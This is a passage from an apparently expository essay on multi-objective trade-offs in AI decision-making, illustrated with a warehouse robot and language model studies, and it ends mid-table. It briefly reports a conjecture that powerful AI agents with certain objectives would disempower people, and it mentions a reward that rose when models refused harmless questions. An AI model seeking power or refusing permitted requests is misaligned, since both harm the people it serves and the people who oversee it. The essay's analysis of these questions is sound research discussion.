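Random error is a bigger problem on a long list, because there are more chances for a policy to look good by luck. Suppose engineers test ten policies that all make 80 deliveries and break four items per shift, and each measurement of breakages has a standard deviation of one item. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 2.5. The policy with that measurement will appear to dominate the other nine, and a manager who chooses it will expect about 2.5 breakages per shift but get an average of four. Engineers can correct this by testing the shortlisted policies again on fresh shifts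 and showing only the new results. They can also show a range for each outcome, as the disease control tool does, to warn the manager not to rely on small differences.

Adding columns to the table reduces the risk of leaving out something important, but it makes choosing harder. If 256 options had random scores on two unrelated objectives, about six would be on the Pareto front. With 11 unrelated objectives, at least 224 would be, because one option is very unlikely to beat another on all of them. The Amsterdam example had only 75 on the front, presumably because many of its delays and queues rise and fall together. With more than a handful of columns, the chooser needs software to filter the list, and the assumptions built into that software then affect the choice.

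### Decisions that come too fast for a person

A self-driving car must choose a path many times a minute. Wang says that the standard method scores each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other terms, and that engineers tune the weights on test scenarios. Wang accepts that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and create serious hazards. The same probably applies to automated trading and to some medical and military systems.

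Choosing a policy in advance avoids part of this difficulty. The warehouse manager picks B once, and the robot then makes thousands of decisions without asking. But the manager has approved only totals. A policy that breaks four items per shift may break mugs or crates of medicine, and the manager may not have thought about medicine when comparing B with A. Similarly, a city that approves a fleet of cars because of its average accident rate has not seen how the cars divide the risk between passengers and cyclists. Adding a column for each of these would lengthen the list again.

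Wang suggests paying most attention to hard choices that agents don't have to make often or quickly. For example, a robot that moves a crate of medicine twice a week could stop and ask before each move.

### When a group has to choose

Suppose the warehouse has three managers instead of one, with exchange rates of 1, 4 and 12 deliveries per breakage. They prefer A, B and C respectively. If they vote on pairs of policies, B beats every other policy by at least two votes to one. If they average their exchange rates instead, they get about 5.7, which also selects B. But averaging gives managers a reason to exaggerate. If the third manager claims a rate of 40, the average rises to 15 and the robot runs C, which that manager prefers. The same claim would not change the result of the vote.

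With two objectives and weighted sums, the policy preferred by the manager with the middle exchange rate always wins a majority vote. With three objectives, there may be no winner. Suppose one manager cares only about deliveries, another only about breakages and a third only about noise, and they score three policies as follows, where higher is better.

| Policy | Deliveries | Few breakages | Quiet |
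|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

P beats Q by two votes to one, Q beats R, and R beats P. Whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. Baum and Slavkovik cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can have all of a short list of desirable properties.

Baum and Slavkovik give the most developed version of the objection for groups. They divide a machine's moral decision into three stages:

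1. Moral evaluation identifies which facts about each option matter morally and judges the options by them.
2. Moral assessment uses those judgements to sort the options into permissible and impermissible ones.
3. Moral decision selects one of the permissible options and carries it out.

Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. At the first stage, three facts matter: the photograph shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is a historical document. The nudity counts for removing the post and against keeping it. The public domain status counts for keeping it and is neutral on removing it. The historical value counts for keeping it and against removing it. If the program counts the points in favour, keeping the post wins by two to one. At the second stage, a rule that requires at least two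 points in favour permits only keeping the post, while a rule that rejects any option with a point against it permits neither option. People who agree about the photograph can therefore still get different decisions if they use different rules.

Many proposals for AI alignment respond to such disputes by asking people what they want and combining the answers. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral question, because somebody must still decide who takes part, how to record their views and which rule combines them. They warn that these decisions may end up hidden in a trained model or a vaguely defined procedure. The Moral Machine, an online study of what self-driving cars should do in accidents, illustrates this. In *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, Mannion, Heintz and colleagues describe how the study turned tens of millions of choices between pairs of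 scenarios into approximate models of collective preferences. They caution that such models depend on carefully designed surveys and may not carry over to real situations. A participant who disliked the result could not easily tell whether it was due to the other participants, the scenarios or the model.

Defenders of fair procedures, including Gabriel and Keeling, whom Baum and Slavkovik discuss, want to derive principles for AI from a fair process of deliberation. Their best answer to the objection is that a procedure can be an improvement without being morally neutral. People who disagree about how to weigh breakages against other goals may still agree that the warehouse staff should have a vote, that nobody should vote twice and that the count should be public. Those are moral judgements, but they are often less controversial than the question they help to settle. A fair vote also gives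 the losing side a reason to accept the result, which an engineer's private choice of weights doesn't.

Baum and Slavkovik concede much of this. They don't want to reject social aggregation, and they conclude that the best available procedures state their assumptions, allow scrutiny and remain open to revision. They also think some decisions should not be made by majority. A person who wants a phone to block images of nudity should be able to choose that setting themselves, and a doctor may need a veto over a medical system.

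The defence answers the complaint that the wrong people set the trade-off, but it doesn't show that whoever sets it will do so well. The three managers could vote fairly and choose B while the insurance company that pays for breakages has no vote. A fair vote doesn't make up for a bad decision about who takes part.

### Language models with a trade-off that users set

Developers of language models have begun to let users set the trade-off. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a model whose instructions begin with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, they varied the percentages and rewarded each answer with the matching weighted sum. A user can change the trade-off by editing the line. Training took about nine hours on graphics processors, a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each trade-off.

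This differs from choosing a policy in the warehouse, because the user states weights without first seeing the outcomes. Percentages, like any other weights, also depend on the units of the rewards, so a warehouse manager who asked for "50% deliveries, 50% care" could get A. The user can read the answer and try another setting, but they learn as little about the model's general behaviour from one answer as the manager learns about the robot's from one shift.

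The effect of a setting also depends on which weights the developers used in training. When Lee and colleagues trained mostly on balanced weights, the model offered a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but almost none between humour and helpfulness. Training on more extreme weights restored the humour range. Their own method keeps shifting training towards the weights the model currently handles worst. Without a correction like this, a user could change the setting and see little effect, and only the developers could find out why.

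Other systems change what users have to specify. In *MATO* (2026), users state their objectives in plain sentences, such as a request for concise language, each with its own weight, so they can add objectives the developers never thought of. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) treats setting weights by hand as a burden on users and trains a small extra module to infer suitable weights from each prompt. Users then have nothing to specify, but they also have no list of outcomes to inspect, so the trade-off is harder to see than under a single fixed formula.

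Another problem with letting users choose is that other people may bear the consequences. Lee and colleagues illustrate the 80 percent setting with a question about how to make a bomb. A user who prefers 100 percent helpfulness may be choosing exactly the trade-off they want, at the expense of people who have no say. The user is the obvious person to decide on objectives such as humour or length, but where others could be harmed, developers have good reason to set limits that users can't change.

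Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, let developers make the choice but keep it visible. They turned the published constitution for Claude, Anthropic's language model, into 329 separately scored items, such as overstating certainty or facilitating harm, and used the 89 that were relevant enough for their experiments. They derived the items' starting weights from AI judgements guided by the constitution. They then changed selected weights, trained three open models on the results and measured the models' behaviour.

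A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful. The researchers measured both at each setting, so a developer could pick a point on the resulting curve, much as the manager picks from the table. Keeping the weights separate also let the researchers see that their starting weights mistakenly rewarded sycophancy. After they penalized it, the trained models were much less swayed by users' opinions, even on topics left out of the training. With a single overall score, the researchers would have had to infer that incentive from the model's behaviour.

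Gaebler and colleagues say that their framework doesn't determine which priorities a model should have. They wrote so many items because changing the weight on one behaviour can shift others that no item covers. Having many items makes the list safer but too long for most users to read, so in practice a few specialists would choose the priorities.

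## Reply two: choose a policy that does well under many weightings

Choosing from a list requires somebody who can look at the outcomes and decide between them. A second reply to the objection requires less. If one policy is acceptable under every plausible set of weights, nobody has to know which set is right. In the warehouse, two managers who put the exchange rate *k* at 4 and 8 can agree on B without settling which rate is right. The choice is harder when different policies are best at different rates, because the designers then need a rule for comparing policies across the whole range.

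### Worst-case value and minimax regret

Let *W* be the set of weights that the designers consider plausible. Two rules are common:

worst-case value of π = the lowest score of π at any weights in *W*

maximum regret of π = the largest value, over all weights in *W*, of (best available score − score of π)

The first rule is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case value. The second, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. Suppose the manager is sure only that *k* lies between 1 and 20, and the warehouse runs only fixed policies.

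| Policy | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 20 | Regret at *k* = 1 | Regret at *k* = 20 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | −140 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| B | 76 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 49 | 30 | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| E | 57.2 | 4 | 30.8 | 26 | 30.8 |

Each policy's score falls in a straight line as *k* rises. The best available score at each *k* is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve. The gap between that curve and any one policy's line is also convex, so checking the two ends of the range is enough to find the largest gap.

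Minimax regret selects B, narrowly ahead of E. Worst-case value selects C, because every policy scores lowest at *k* = 20 and C does best there. A designer who set *k* = 20 would also have chosen C, so in this example the worst-case rule uses only the upper limit of *k*.

With B, the warehouse loses at most 30 points per shift if the true rate is anywhere in the range. A designer who guessed *k* = 1 and trained A could lose 170. If the robot may choose between policies at random, running B on 68 percent of shifts and C on the rest reduces the maximum regret to about 20.5.

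### A range is still a specification

The choice depends on where the range ends. The table keeps the lower limit at 1 and raises the upper one.

| Upper limit on *k* | Maximum regret of B | Maximum regret of E | Maximum regret of C | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 30.8 | 39 | B |
| 25 | 45 | 35 | 39 | E |
| 40 | 90 | 62 | 39 | C |

The selection changes from B to E when the upper limit reaches about 20.3, and from E to C at about 27.2. The lower limit matters too, since with a range from 3 to 20, C has the smallest maximum regret, at 21. If the true rate is 5, a manager who widens the range to be safe gives up 14 points per shift by running E, or 15 by running C.

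E wins at a limit of 25 because it is never very far behind the best policy, even though it is not the best at any single rate.

The result also depends on the unit used to measure regret. The tables use deliveries. Dividing each regret by *k* converts it to breakages. The figures stay the same at *k* = 1, but at *k* = 20 A's regret of 170 deliveries becomes 8.5 breakages. Over the range from 1 to 20, A then has the smallest maximum regret, 8.5 against 12 for B, even though the plausible rates and the ranking of policies at each rate have not changed. Someone has to judge which unit to use, and deliveries are better if the manager knows what a delivery is worth and is unsure only about breakages.

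A range is still easier to state than a single number. A manager who can't defend a rate of 5 may be confident that 1 is too low and 20 is too high, perhaps because the cheapest and most expensive items in stock suggest those limits. But the range is itself a specification, and the guarantee fails if the true rate lies outside it. At a true rate of 40, B loses 90 points per shift.

### Narrowing the range with questions

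Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, apply minimax regret to decision processes in which the reward is known only to lie within certain limits, such as an expert's upper and lower bounds. Their software alternates between planning and asking. In outline:

1. It computes the policy with the smallest maximum regret, along with the reward under which that policy does worst.
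2. If the regret is acceptably low, it stops and returns the policy.
3. Otherwise it asks the user a question, for example whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is at least some number *b*.
4. It discards every reward that contradicts the answer and returns to the first step.

In the warehouse, the software might ask whether avoiding a breakage is worth at least ten deliveries. If the manager says no, the range shrinks to 1 to 10, and B's maximum regret falls from 30 to 12. If the manager says yes, the range becomes 10 to 20, and C has no regret. A warehouse that can tolerate a loss of 15 points needs only this one question, and nobody has to state the exact rate. But the software treats each answer as final. If the true rate is 15 and the manager mistakenly says no, the software rules out the true rate and recommends B, which loses 15 points per shift, more than the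 calculated maximum of 12.

Finding the exact minimax regret is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large problems. Regan and Boutilier reduce the computation by comparing the candidate policy only with policies that are best for at least one remaining reward. Each answer eliminates some of these policies, which leaves room to add others that improve the approximation. On small, randomly generated problems, using 500 of them brought the error below 1 percent of its initial level. The maximum regret of the policy that the software returns exceeds the true minimum by at most twice the error.

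They prefer minimax regret to worst-case value because, they say, worst-case value leads to conservative policies and is a much poorer guide to which questions to ask. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011), a companion paper, extends the approach to rewards that add up several attributes, as a weighted sum does. They tested it on computer systems that manage themselves and on assistive technology.

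### When no ranking is satisfactory

Minimax regret assumes that one of the rewards in the set is the right one. But Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that there may be no satisfactory ranking of outcomes for some high-stakes decisions, such as those made by systems that allocate medical resources or assess the risk posed by criminal defendants.

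The argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four principles that many people find hard to reject:

1. Some population A, in which everyone has an equally excellent life, is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.
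2. Improving every life in A and adding people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't make things worse.
3. If enough people are added, an equal population of the same total size, in which everyone is slightly better off than the added people, is at least as good as the unequal one.
4. Making everyone in that equal population a little happier makes it better.

By the last three principles, the final population is better than A. But the lives in it may be barely worth living, so by the first principle A is at least as good. Any complete ranking of populations must therefore violate at least one of the four. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among freedom, fairness, knowledge and other goods, and argues that exchange rates don't resolve them. For example, a weighted sum of total and average well-being might look sensible today, but if technology allowed a much larger population, the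 total would far outweigh the average.

Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the principles. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system while people disagree so widely, and proposes making the objective uncertain. It could be a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two comparisons in the cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it. Alternatively, the objective could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the *n* principles in such a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be 1/*n* or more, which is 25 percent for four principles.

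An uncertain agent still has to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but concedes that none is ideal. One suggested rule is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise to ask a person. If every *k* from 1 to 20 is equally likely, C has a 53 percent chance of being the best of the warehouse's policies, B has 39 percent and A has 8 percent. C leads by 14 percentage points, so the robot would ask if the required margin were 20.

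Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley proves neither conjecture, and the second seems doubtful as stated. An agent that is unsure between several formulas can average them and pursue the average as relentlessly as any other objective. Averaging the rates from 1 to 20 gives 10.5, which selects C without asking the manager. Any safety benefit would have to come from the agent's rule for acting under uncertainty, such as asking when the lead is small.

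### Letting moral theories vote

Averaging also needs a common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) considers an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Its designers give each theory a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. If the agent adds up the theories' scores, weighted by credence, a theory that uses larger numbers gets more influence. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for voting rules in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its scores.

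They tested two rules in small simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent diverts it. In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the agent multiplies those votes by its credence in the theory. Each theory learns to vote in the way that best serves its goals. In variance voting, the agent rescales the theories' scores so that each theory's scores vary by the same amount over the situations the agent encounters, then derives the votes directly from the rescaled scores.

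One test offers three actions. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed. Deontology, as defined in this test, counts only harm that the agent causes and gives the most weight to using a person as a means.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Push a large man in front of it | −1 | −4 |

Diverting the trolley is a natural compromise when *X* is large. Variance voting chose it when the two credences were similar, but Nash voting almost never did, because the theory with the higher credence put its whole voting budget on its favourite action and won. For the same reason, the number of people on the track did not affect the result of Nash voting in a simpler test with a single decision.

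Variance voting has a different fault. When Ecoffet and Lehman added an action that would harm 300 people, which both theories reject, the agent never took it but often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The added action greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, so rescaling shrinks the utilitarian differences between the other options. In a single decision with five people on the main track and one on the other, the two theories' preferences are equally strong after rescaling without the added action. With it, the deontological preference for doing nothing is almost eight times as strong as the utilitarian preference for diverting.

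Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one voting rule over the other, and suggest that different situations may call for different compromises. Their agents can adapt to new credences without retraining, which makes an error in the credences easier to correct. But the credences come from the designer's beliefs or a survey, and someone has to pick the voting rule. Designers make these two choices instead of setting exchange rates between theories, and the trolley tests show that the choice of voting rule can determine who is harmed.

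### Acting only when every weighting agrees

Wang proposes a more cautious design for choices between incommensurable options. The agent scores the options with several formulas whose weights differ slightly, each representing one permissible way to make the trade-off. If the same option scores highest under every formula, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice.

Suppose the robot that handles heirlooms uses rates of 4, 8 and 15.

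| Policy | Score at *k* = 4 | Score at *k* = 8 | Score at *k* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 4 | −80 |
| B | 64 | 48 | 20 |
| C | 46 | 42 | 35 |

All three formulas rank B above A, so the agent can reject A on its own. They rank B and C differently, and one extra delivery under B would not change that. This design therefore passes the small improvement test that a single formula fails.

Wang distinguishes this design from robust optimization, which uses a continuous range of weights and assumes that one set of weights in it is correct. With two objectives, using a range instead of a handful of formulas makes little difference, because the gap between two policies' scores changes linearly with *k*. If one policy scores higher under the formulas at both ends of the range, it also scores higher under every formula between them. The more important difference is that when the formulas rank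 the policies differently, minimax regret still selects one, while Wang's agent stops.

When an agent has no preference among its options, it can hand the choice to a person, pick at random or, in principle, revise its own objectives until it has one. Wang points out that people are often too slow to make the choice. Picking at random is quick and uses few resources, but it breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does, which may matter if people want to hold the agent accountable. Wang knows of no technology that would let an agent revise its objectives as people do, and doubts that the benefits would justify the risk of the agent adopting goals its designers don't share.

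Nobody has tested the ensemble, and Wang expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single formula. Its behaviour depends on how far apart the designers set the weights. With rates of 3, 5 and 9, every formula would choose B and the ensemble would never report a hard choice, while with a very wide spread it would interrupt constantly.

### Training against the worst-case weights

Other researchers let the weights vary without limits. The worst weights for a given policy then put everything on its lowest score, so the worst-case rule becomes to make the lowest score as high as possible. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that an algorithm can find this highest achievable minimum by searching for the weights that minimize the highest weighted sum any policy can achieve.

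At those weights, several policies can tie. In one example from Park and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. The best policy is to toss a fair coin between the first two, which averages 1.5 on each objective. But the worst-case weights are equal, and at those weights always taking just one of these two actions gets the same weighted score. To find policies like the coin toss, they add a small bonus for randomness, which makes the agent divide its choices between tied actions.

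Max-min training removes the need for weights, but it still compares scores on different objectives directly. Suppose the warehouse grades deliveries from 0 for none to 1 for a hundred, and breakages from 1 for none to 0 for twelve. B's grades are 0.8 and 0.67, and it wins because every other policy's lower grade is below 0.67. If the breakage grade instead reaches 0 at six breakages, E wins with grades of 0.6 and 0.53. The choice of grading scale can therefore change which policy wins, just as a choice of weights can.

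*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the max-min idea while a language model is writing, without asking the user for weights. The model proposes 16 continuations, each 16 tokens long. For each continuation, a separate predictor for each objective estimates the score the finished answer would get. The software then finds the weights that are worst for the current options, picks the continuation with the highest weighted sum and repeats the process.

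They tested a two-billion-parameter model on helpfulness and harmlessness, using GPT-4o as the judge. An answer won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower of the two scores for the original model's answer. The robust method won 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for the same procedure with equal weights. Even on a thousand test questions, a gap that small could be chance. In a test with five objectives, scored by reward models, training with equal weights reduced safety while improving the other objectives, and the robust method preserved safety better. The robust method also beat equal weights with up to ten objectives, although both methods did worse as the number grew.

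Finding the worst-case weights added less than 4.5 percent to the time per word compared with similar methods, but all of these methods took about ten times as long as the original model. Designers must also set a parameter that determines how strongly the method favours the lowest score. When this parameter is low, the method behaves much like one with equal weights.

Lee and colleagues address a different uncertainty, that developers can't know in advance which weights users will choose. Their method trains the model most on the weights it handles worst. They tested it at 11 settings between full harmlessness and full helpfulness. At its worst setting, their model had an average weighted reward of 0.760, compared with 0.407 for the next-best method. When the objectives were humour and helpfulness, the figures were 1.084 and 0.665. On a summarization task, where the two objectives barely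 conflicted, another method did better, with −0.184 against their −0.282.

*MATO* combines the user's stated weights with worst-case weights. While the model writes, the software raises the weights of neglected objectives, but a parameter limits how far the weights can move from the user's settings. Users keep some control, and the developers decide how much by setting the parameter.

### Objectives that no weighting includes

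All of these methods guard only against wrong weights on the listed objectives. Suppose engineers find a version of B that makes 81 deliveries instead of 80 and still breaks four items, but blocks the fire exits. If nobody listed keeping the exits clear as an objective, this policy scores one point more than B at every exchange rate. It has a higher worst-case value and a lower maximum regret. It also ranks higher under every formula in Wang's ensemble, and that agreement could give the manager false confidence.

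Faulty measurements cause the same problem. Lee and colleagues rescored answers from all the methods they compared and found that one of the harmlessness rewards was higher when models refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A separate scoring model penalized the same refusals. Their training method could change the weight on harmlessness, but not what the reward measured.

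Once somebody has listed clear fire exits as an objective, a robust method can work with a range of weights for it. But if the range includes a very high weight, that objective can dominate the choice, just as raising the upper limit on *k* to 40 leads to C.

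## Reply three: combine the objectives cautiously

Under a weighted sum, enough deliveries can make up for any number of breakages. Under a cautious formula, a large loss on one objective is hard or impossible to make up for with gains on another. Defenders of cautious formulas argue that they reduce the damage when designers get the trade-off wrong, but don't claim that they find the right one.

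### Thresholds and maximin

Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, studied agents that should complete a task without disturbing their surroundings. One of their methods gives the agent one score for the task and another for limiting its impact. The agent first tries to bring the impact score up to a threshold, and uses the task score only to choose among actions that do equally well against that threshold.

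*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual formula for such methods:

capped value = min(τ, *Q*)

Here *Q* is the total score the agent expects on one objective if it takes a certain action, and τ is the threshold. The agent compares the capped values on the top objective and uses the next objective to break ties. With a cap of five breakages per shift, τ is −5, and B wins again. A scores −12, so it would lose no matter how many deliveries it made.

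The ranking changes abruptly at the threshold. A policy with 1,000 deliveries and 5.1 breakages would lose to B, but one with 81 deliveries and 5 breakages would beat it. Learning a policy under this rule is also difficult. Many algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action from the values of the situations that follow it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that this equation doesn't apply to thresholded priorities, so earlier methods had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal. They propose fixes and an alternative training method.

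Maximin, which makes the lowest score as high as possible, needs no threshold, but it counts only the lowest-scoring objective. If a policy scores 0.6 for deliveries and 0.8 for care, raising the care score to 1 leaves its maximin value at 0.6.

### The soft maximin formula

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, looked for a formula between maximin and a plain sum. They wanted to avoid thresholds because designers may not know where to set one, and because people's concern for an objective usually fades gradually instead of stopping at a certain level. Their main proposal is split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA). It transforms each objective's score *x* and adds up the results:

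*f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is above 0

*f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) if *x* is 0 or below

A score of zero means the outcome is neither good nor bad on that objective, and the formula leaves it at zero. Above zero, the logarithm makes each further gain count for less. A gain of 1 adds 0.7, a gain of 10 adds 2.4 and a gain of 100 adds 4.6. Below zero, the exponential makes each further loss count for more. A loss of 1 subtracts 1.7, a loss of 3 subtracts 19 and a loss of 10 subtracts about 22,000.

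The two halves meet at zero with the same slope, so the formula gives almost the same result as a plain sum when gains and losses are very small, but moves away from it as losses grow.

| Loss on one objective | Gain on another objective that makes up for it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 594 |
| 3 | 194 million |

An older formula called MORE uses the exponential for gains as well as losses. When it is shifted so that zero stays at zero, any gain is worth at most 1, so a gain on a single other objective can't make up for a loss of more than 0.69. Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA and MORE in a small simulated world where an agent had to keep collecting food and water and could also collect gold. When they raised gold to 16 times its original value, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, and the MORE agent spent 40. The SFELLA agent gave up only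 a little food and water. The MORE agent eventually visited the gold less often as its value rose, because it already had as much as the formula could reward.

### Bottles, boxes and doors

Smith and colleagues also compared SFELLA with the threshold method and an equally weighted sum on four tasks that Vamplew and colleagues had used. In BreakableBottles, an agent carries two bottles along a corridor of five squares. If it carries both at once, it has a 10 percent chance on each square along the way of dropping one, which then breaks. The agent receives a task reward of 25 points per delivered bottle minus 1 point per step, and a separate safety reward that falls when a bottle lands on the floor. The researchers judged the result by the task reward minus 50 points for each bottle on the floor at the end, a score the agent never received.

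In UnbreakableBottles, the agent can pick dropped bottles up again. In Sokoban, it has to push a box aside, and the quick way leaves the box stuck in a corner, with a penalty of 25 points for each wall the box touches. In Doors, the short route leads through doors that the agent should close behind it, and the penalty is 10 points for each door left open.

Each agent practised 5,000 times, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. During practice, SFELLA averaged 6.5 points in BreakableBottles, compared with 1.8 for the threshold method and 1.5 for the equally weighted sum. It also did slightly better than the threshold method in UnbreakableBottles and Doors. In Sokoban it did much worse, averaging −10.3 points compared with the threshold method's 10.8.

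To find out why SFELLA learned faster in BreakableBottles, the researchers rounded the scores before applying the formula, which made it more step-like. Rounding the safety score to the nearest 100 instead of the nearest 0.01 cut the average from 6.6 to 1.4. This suggests the agent learned faster because small improvements on either objective raised its score.

Varying the reward scale is a better test of the objection, because a designer can get the scale wrong. The researchers multiplied one reward at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100 and changed nothing else. The table gives scores after practice for three of the tasks.

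| Rewards | Method | BreakableBottles | Doors | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Equal weights | 27.4 | 25 | −4 |
| Original | Threshold | 36 | 43 | 40 |
| Original | SFELLA | 36 | 43 | 4.4 |
| Task reward × 100 | Equal weights | 16.3 | 25 | −4 |
| Task reward × 100 | Threshold | 36 | 43 | 40 |
| Task reward × 100 | SFELLA | 36 | 43 | 3.0 |
| Safety reward × 0.01 | Equal weights | 26.4 | 25 | −4 |
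| Safety reward × 0.01 | Threshold | 17.3 | 25 | −4 |
| Safety reward × 0.01 | SFELLA | 7.0 | 25 | −4 |

With the original rewards, SFELLA matched the threshold method in BreakableBottles and Doors, and both clearly beat equal weights. In Sokoban, SFELLA would average 4.4 if it found the safe way in about one repetition in five. In UnbreakableBottles, which the table omits, all three methods scored about 44 because the agent can undo its mistakes there.

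In the three tasks in the table, making the task reward 100 times too large hardly affected the cautious methods, but in UnbreakableBottles SFELLA's score fell from about 44 to 33. The threshold applies only to the safety reward, so the size of the task reward doesn't affect it. SFELLA's logarithm shrinks the error, so a gain of 5,000 counts as 8.5, only about twice the 3.9 for a gain of 50.

Making the safety reward 100 times too small did no harm in UnbreakableBottles but made both methods fail in the other three tasks. The threshold was still in the old units, so it now allowed much more damage. With SFELLA, a loss that should have counted as 3 became 0.03, where the curve is nearly straight. The penalty fell from 19 to 0.03, a factor of more than 600, and in BreakableBottles the agent did worse than one with equal weights. For a weighted sum, exaggerating gains is the same error as understating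 losses by the same factor, but in those three tasks the cautious formulas protected much better against exaggerated gains.

Smith and colleagues predicted that SFELLA would handle changes of scale better than the threshold method, but they describe the evidence as mixed. The threshold method had an advantage because its threshold had been fine-tuned for these tasks, while SFELLA had no such tuning. All four tasks are tiny simulations with two objectives, so they show how the formulas can fail but not how often they would fail in a warehouse.

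### The zero point and the scale

SFELLA needs scores in some unit, measured from some zero point. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas), an earlier version of the work, includes a scaling factor for each objective. It suggests that a person could set these factors or the agent could learn them, but leaves them all at 1.

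Suppose the warehouse uses the correct exchange rate of five deliveries per breakage, so that one unit of *x* is 20 deliveries or 4 breakages. The designers must still decide what counts as zero. They might set zero at a target, such as 70 deliveries and 5 breakages per shift, or at what a robot achieves by standing still, which is no deliveries and no breakages. They can also make both units ten times as large without changing the exchange rate.

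| Zero point | One unit | A | B | C | E | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 deliveries, 5 breakages | 20 deliveries or 4 breakages | −3.84 | 0.63 | −1.03 | −0.21 | B |
| Standing still | 20 deliveries or 4 breakages | −17.29 | −0.11 | 0.97 | 0.37 | C |
| Standing still | 200 deliveries or 40 breakages | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 | B |

In the second row, every breakage counts as a loss and every delivery as a gain, so the formula selects C, which loses the warehouse 15 points per shift at the true rate. The larger units in the third row bring all the scores closer to zero, where the formula behaves more like a plain sum, so it selects B again. Scale therefore determines both the relative weights of the objectives and how cautious the formula is.

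A badly chosen zero point can also make a formula penalize safe behavior. Smith and colleagues tested another formula that subtracts the square of the safety score, on the assumption that this score is never positive. But the four tasks scored changes in the amount of damage, so repairing damage could produce a positive score, which the formula penalized. The formula did much worse than SFELLA in BreakableBottles and Doors, and the researchers discovered the mismatch only when they investigated the poor results.

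Some formulas have a separate setting for caution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) studies language models trained on an uncertain estimate of what people prefer. It derives a single formula that covers several earlier methods:

cautious reward = −β ln E[ e^(−*r*/β) ]

where *r* is the uncertain reward and E is the average over its possible values. When β is very large, the result is the ordinary average, and as β approaches zero it becomes the lowest possible value. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula simplifies to μ − σ²/2β.

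The same formula can combine grades on several objectives. On the earlier scale, where the breakage grade reaches 0 at six breakages, the two grades are 0.5 and 0.83 for C, and 0.6 and 0.53 for E. C has the higher average and E the higher minimum, so the formula selects C when β is above about 0.09 and E when it is below. In the paper's setting, designers don't tune caution separately because β already limits how far training moves the model from its original behaviour, but nothing comparable fixes β for the warehouse.

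### How a bad option can change the choice

Designers might try to avoid choosing a scale by letting the list of policies determine it. On each objective, the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the list is A, B, C and E, equal weights and maximin then both select B.

Suppose engineers add a reckless policy F, unrelated to the earlier policy of that name, which makes 110 deliveries and breaks 40 items per shift. F scores −90 at the true rate of five deliveries per breakage, so no sensible manager would run it. But adding F extends the range of both objectives, so the engineers have to recalculate every grade.

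| Policy | Grades without F (deliveries, breakages) | Sum | Lowest | Grades with F (deliveries, breakages) | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.83, 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.72 |
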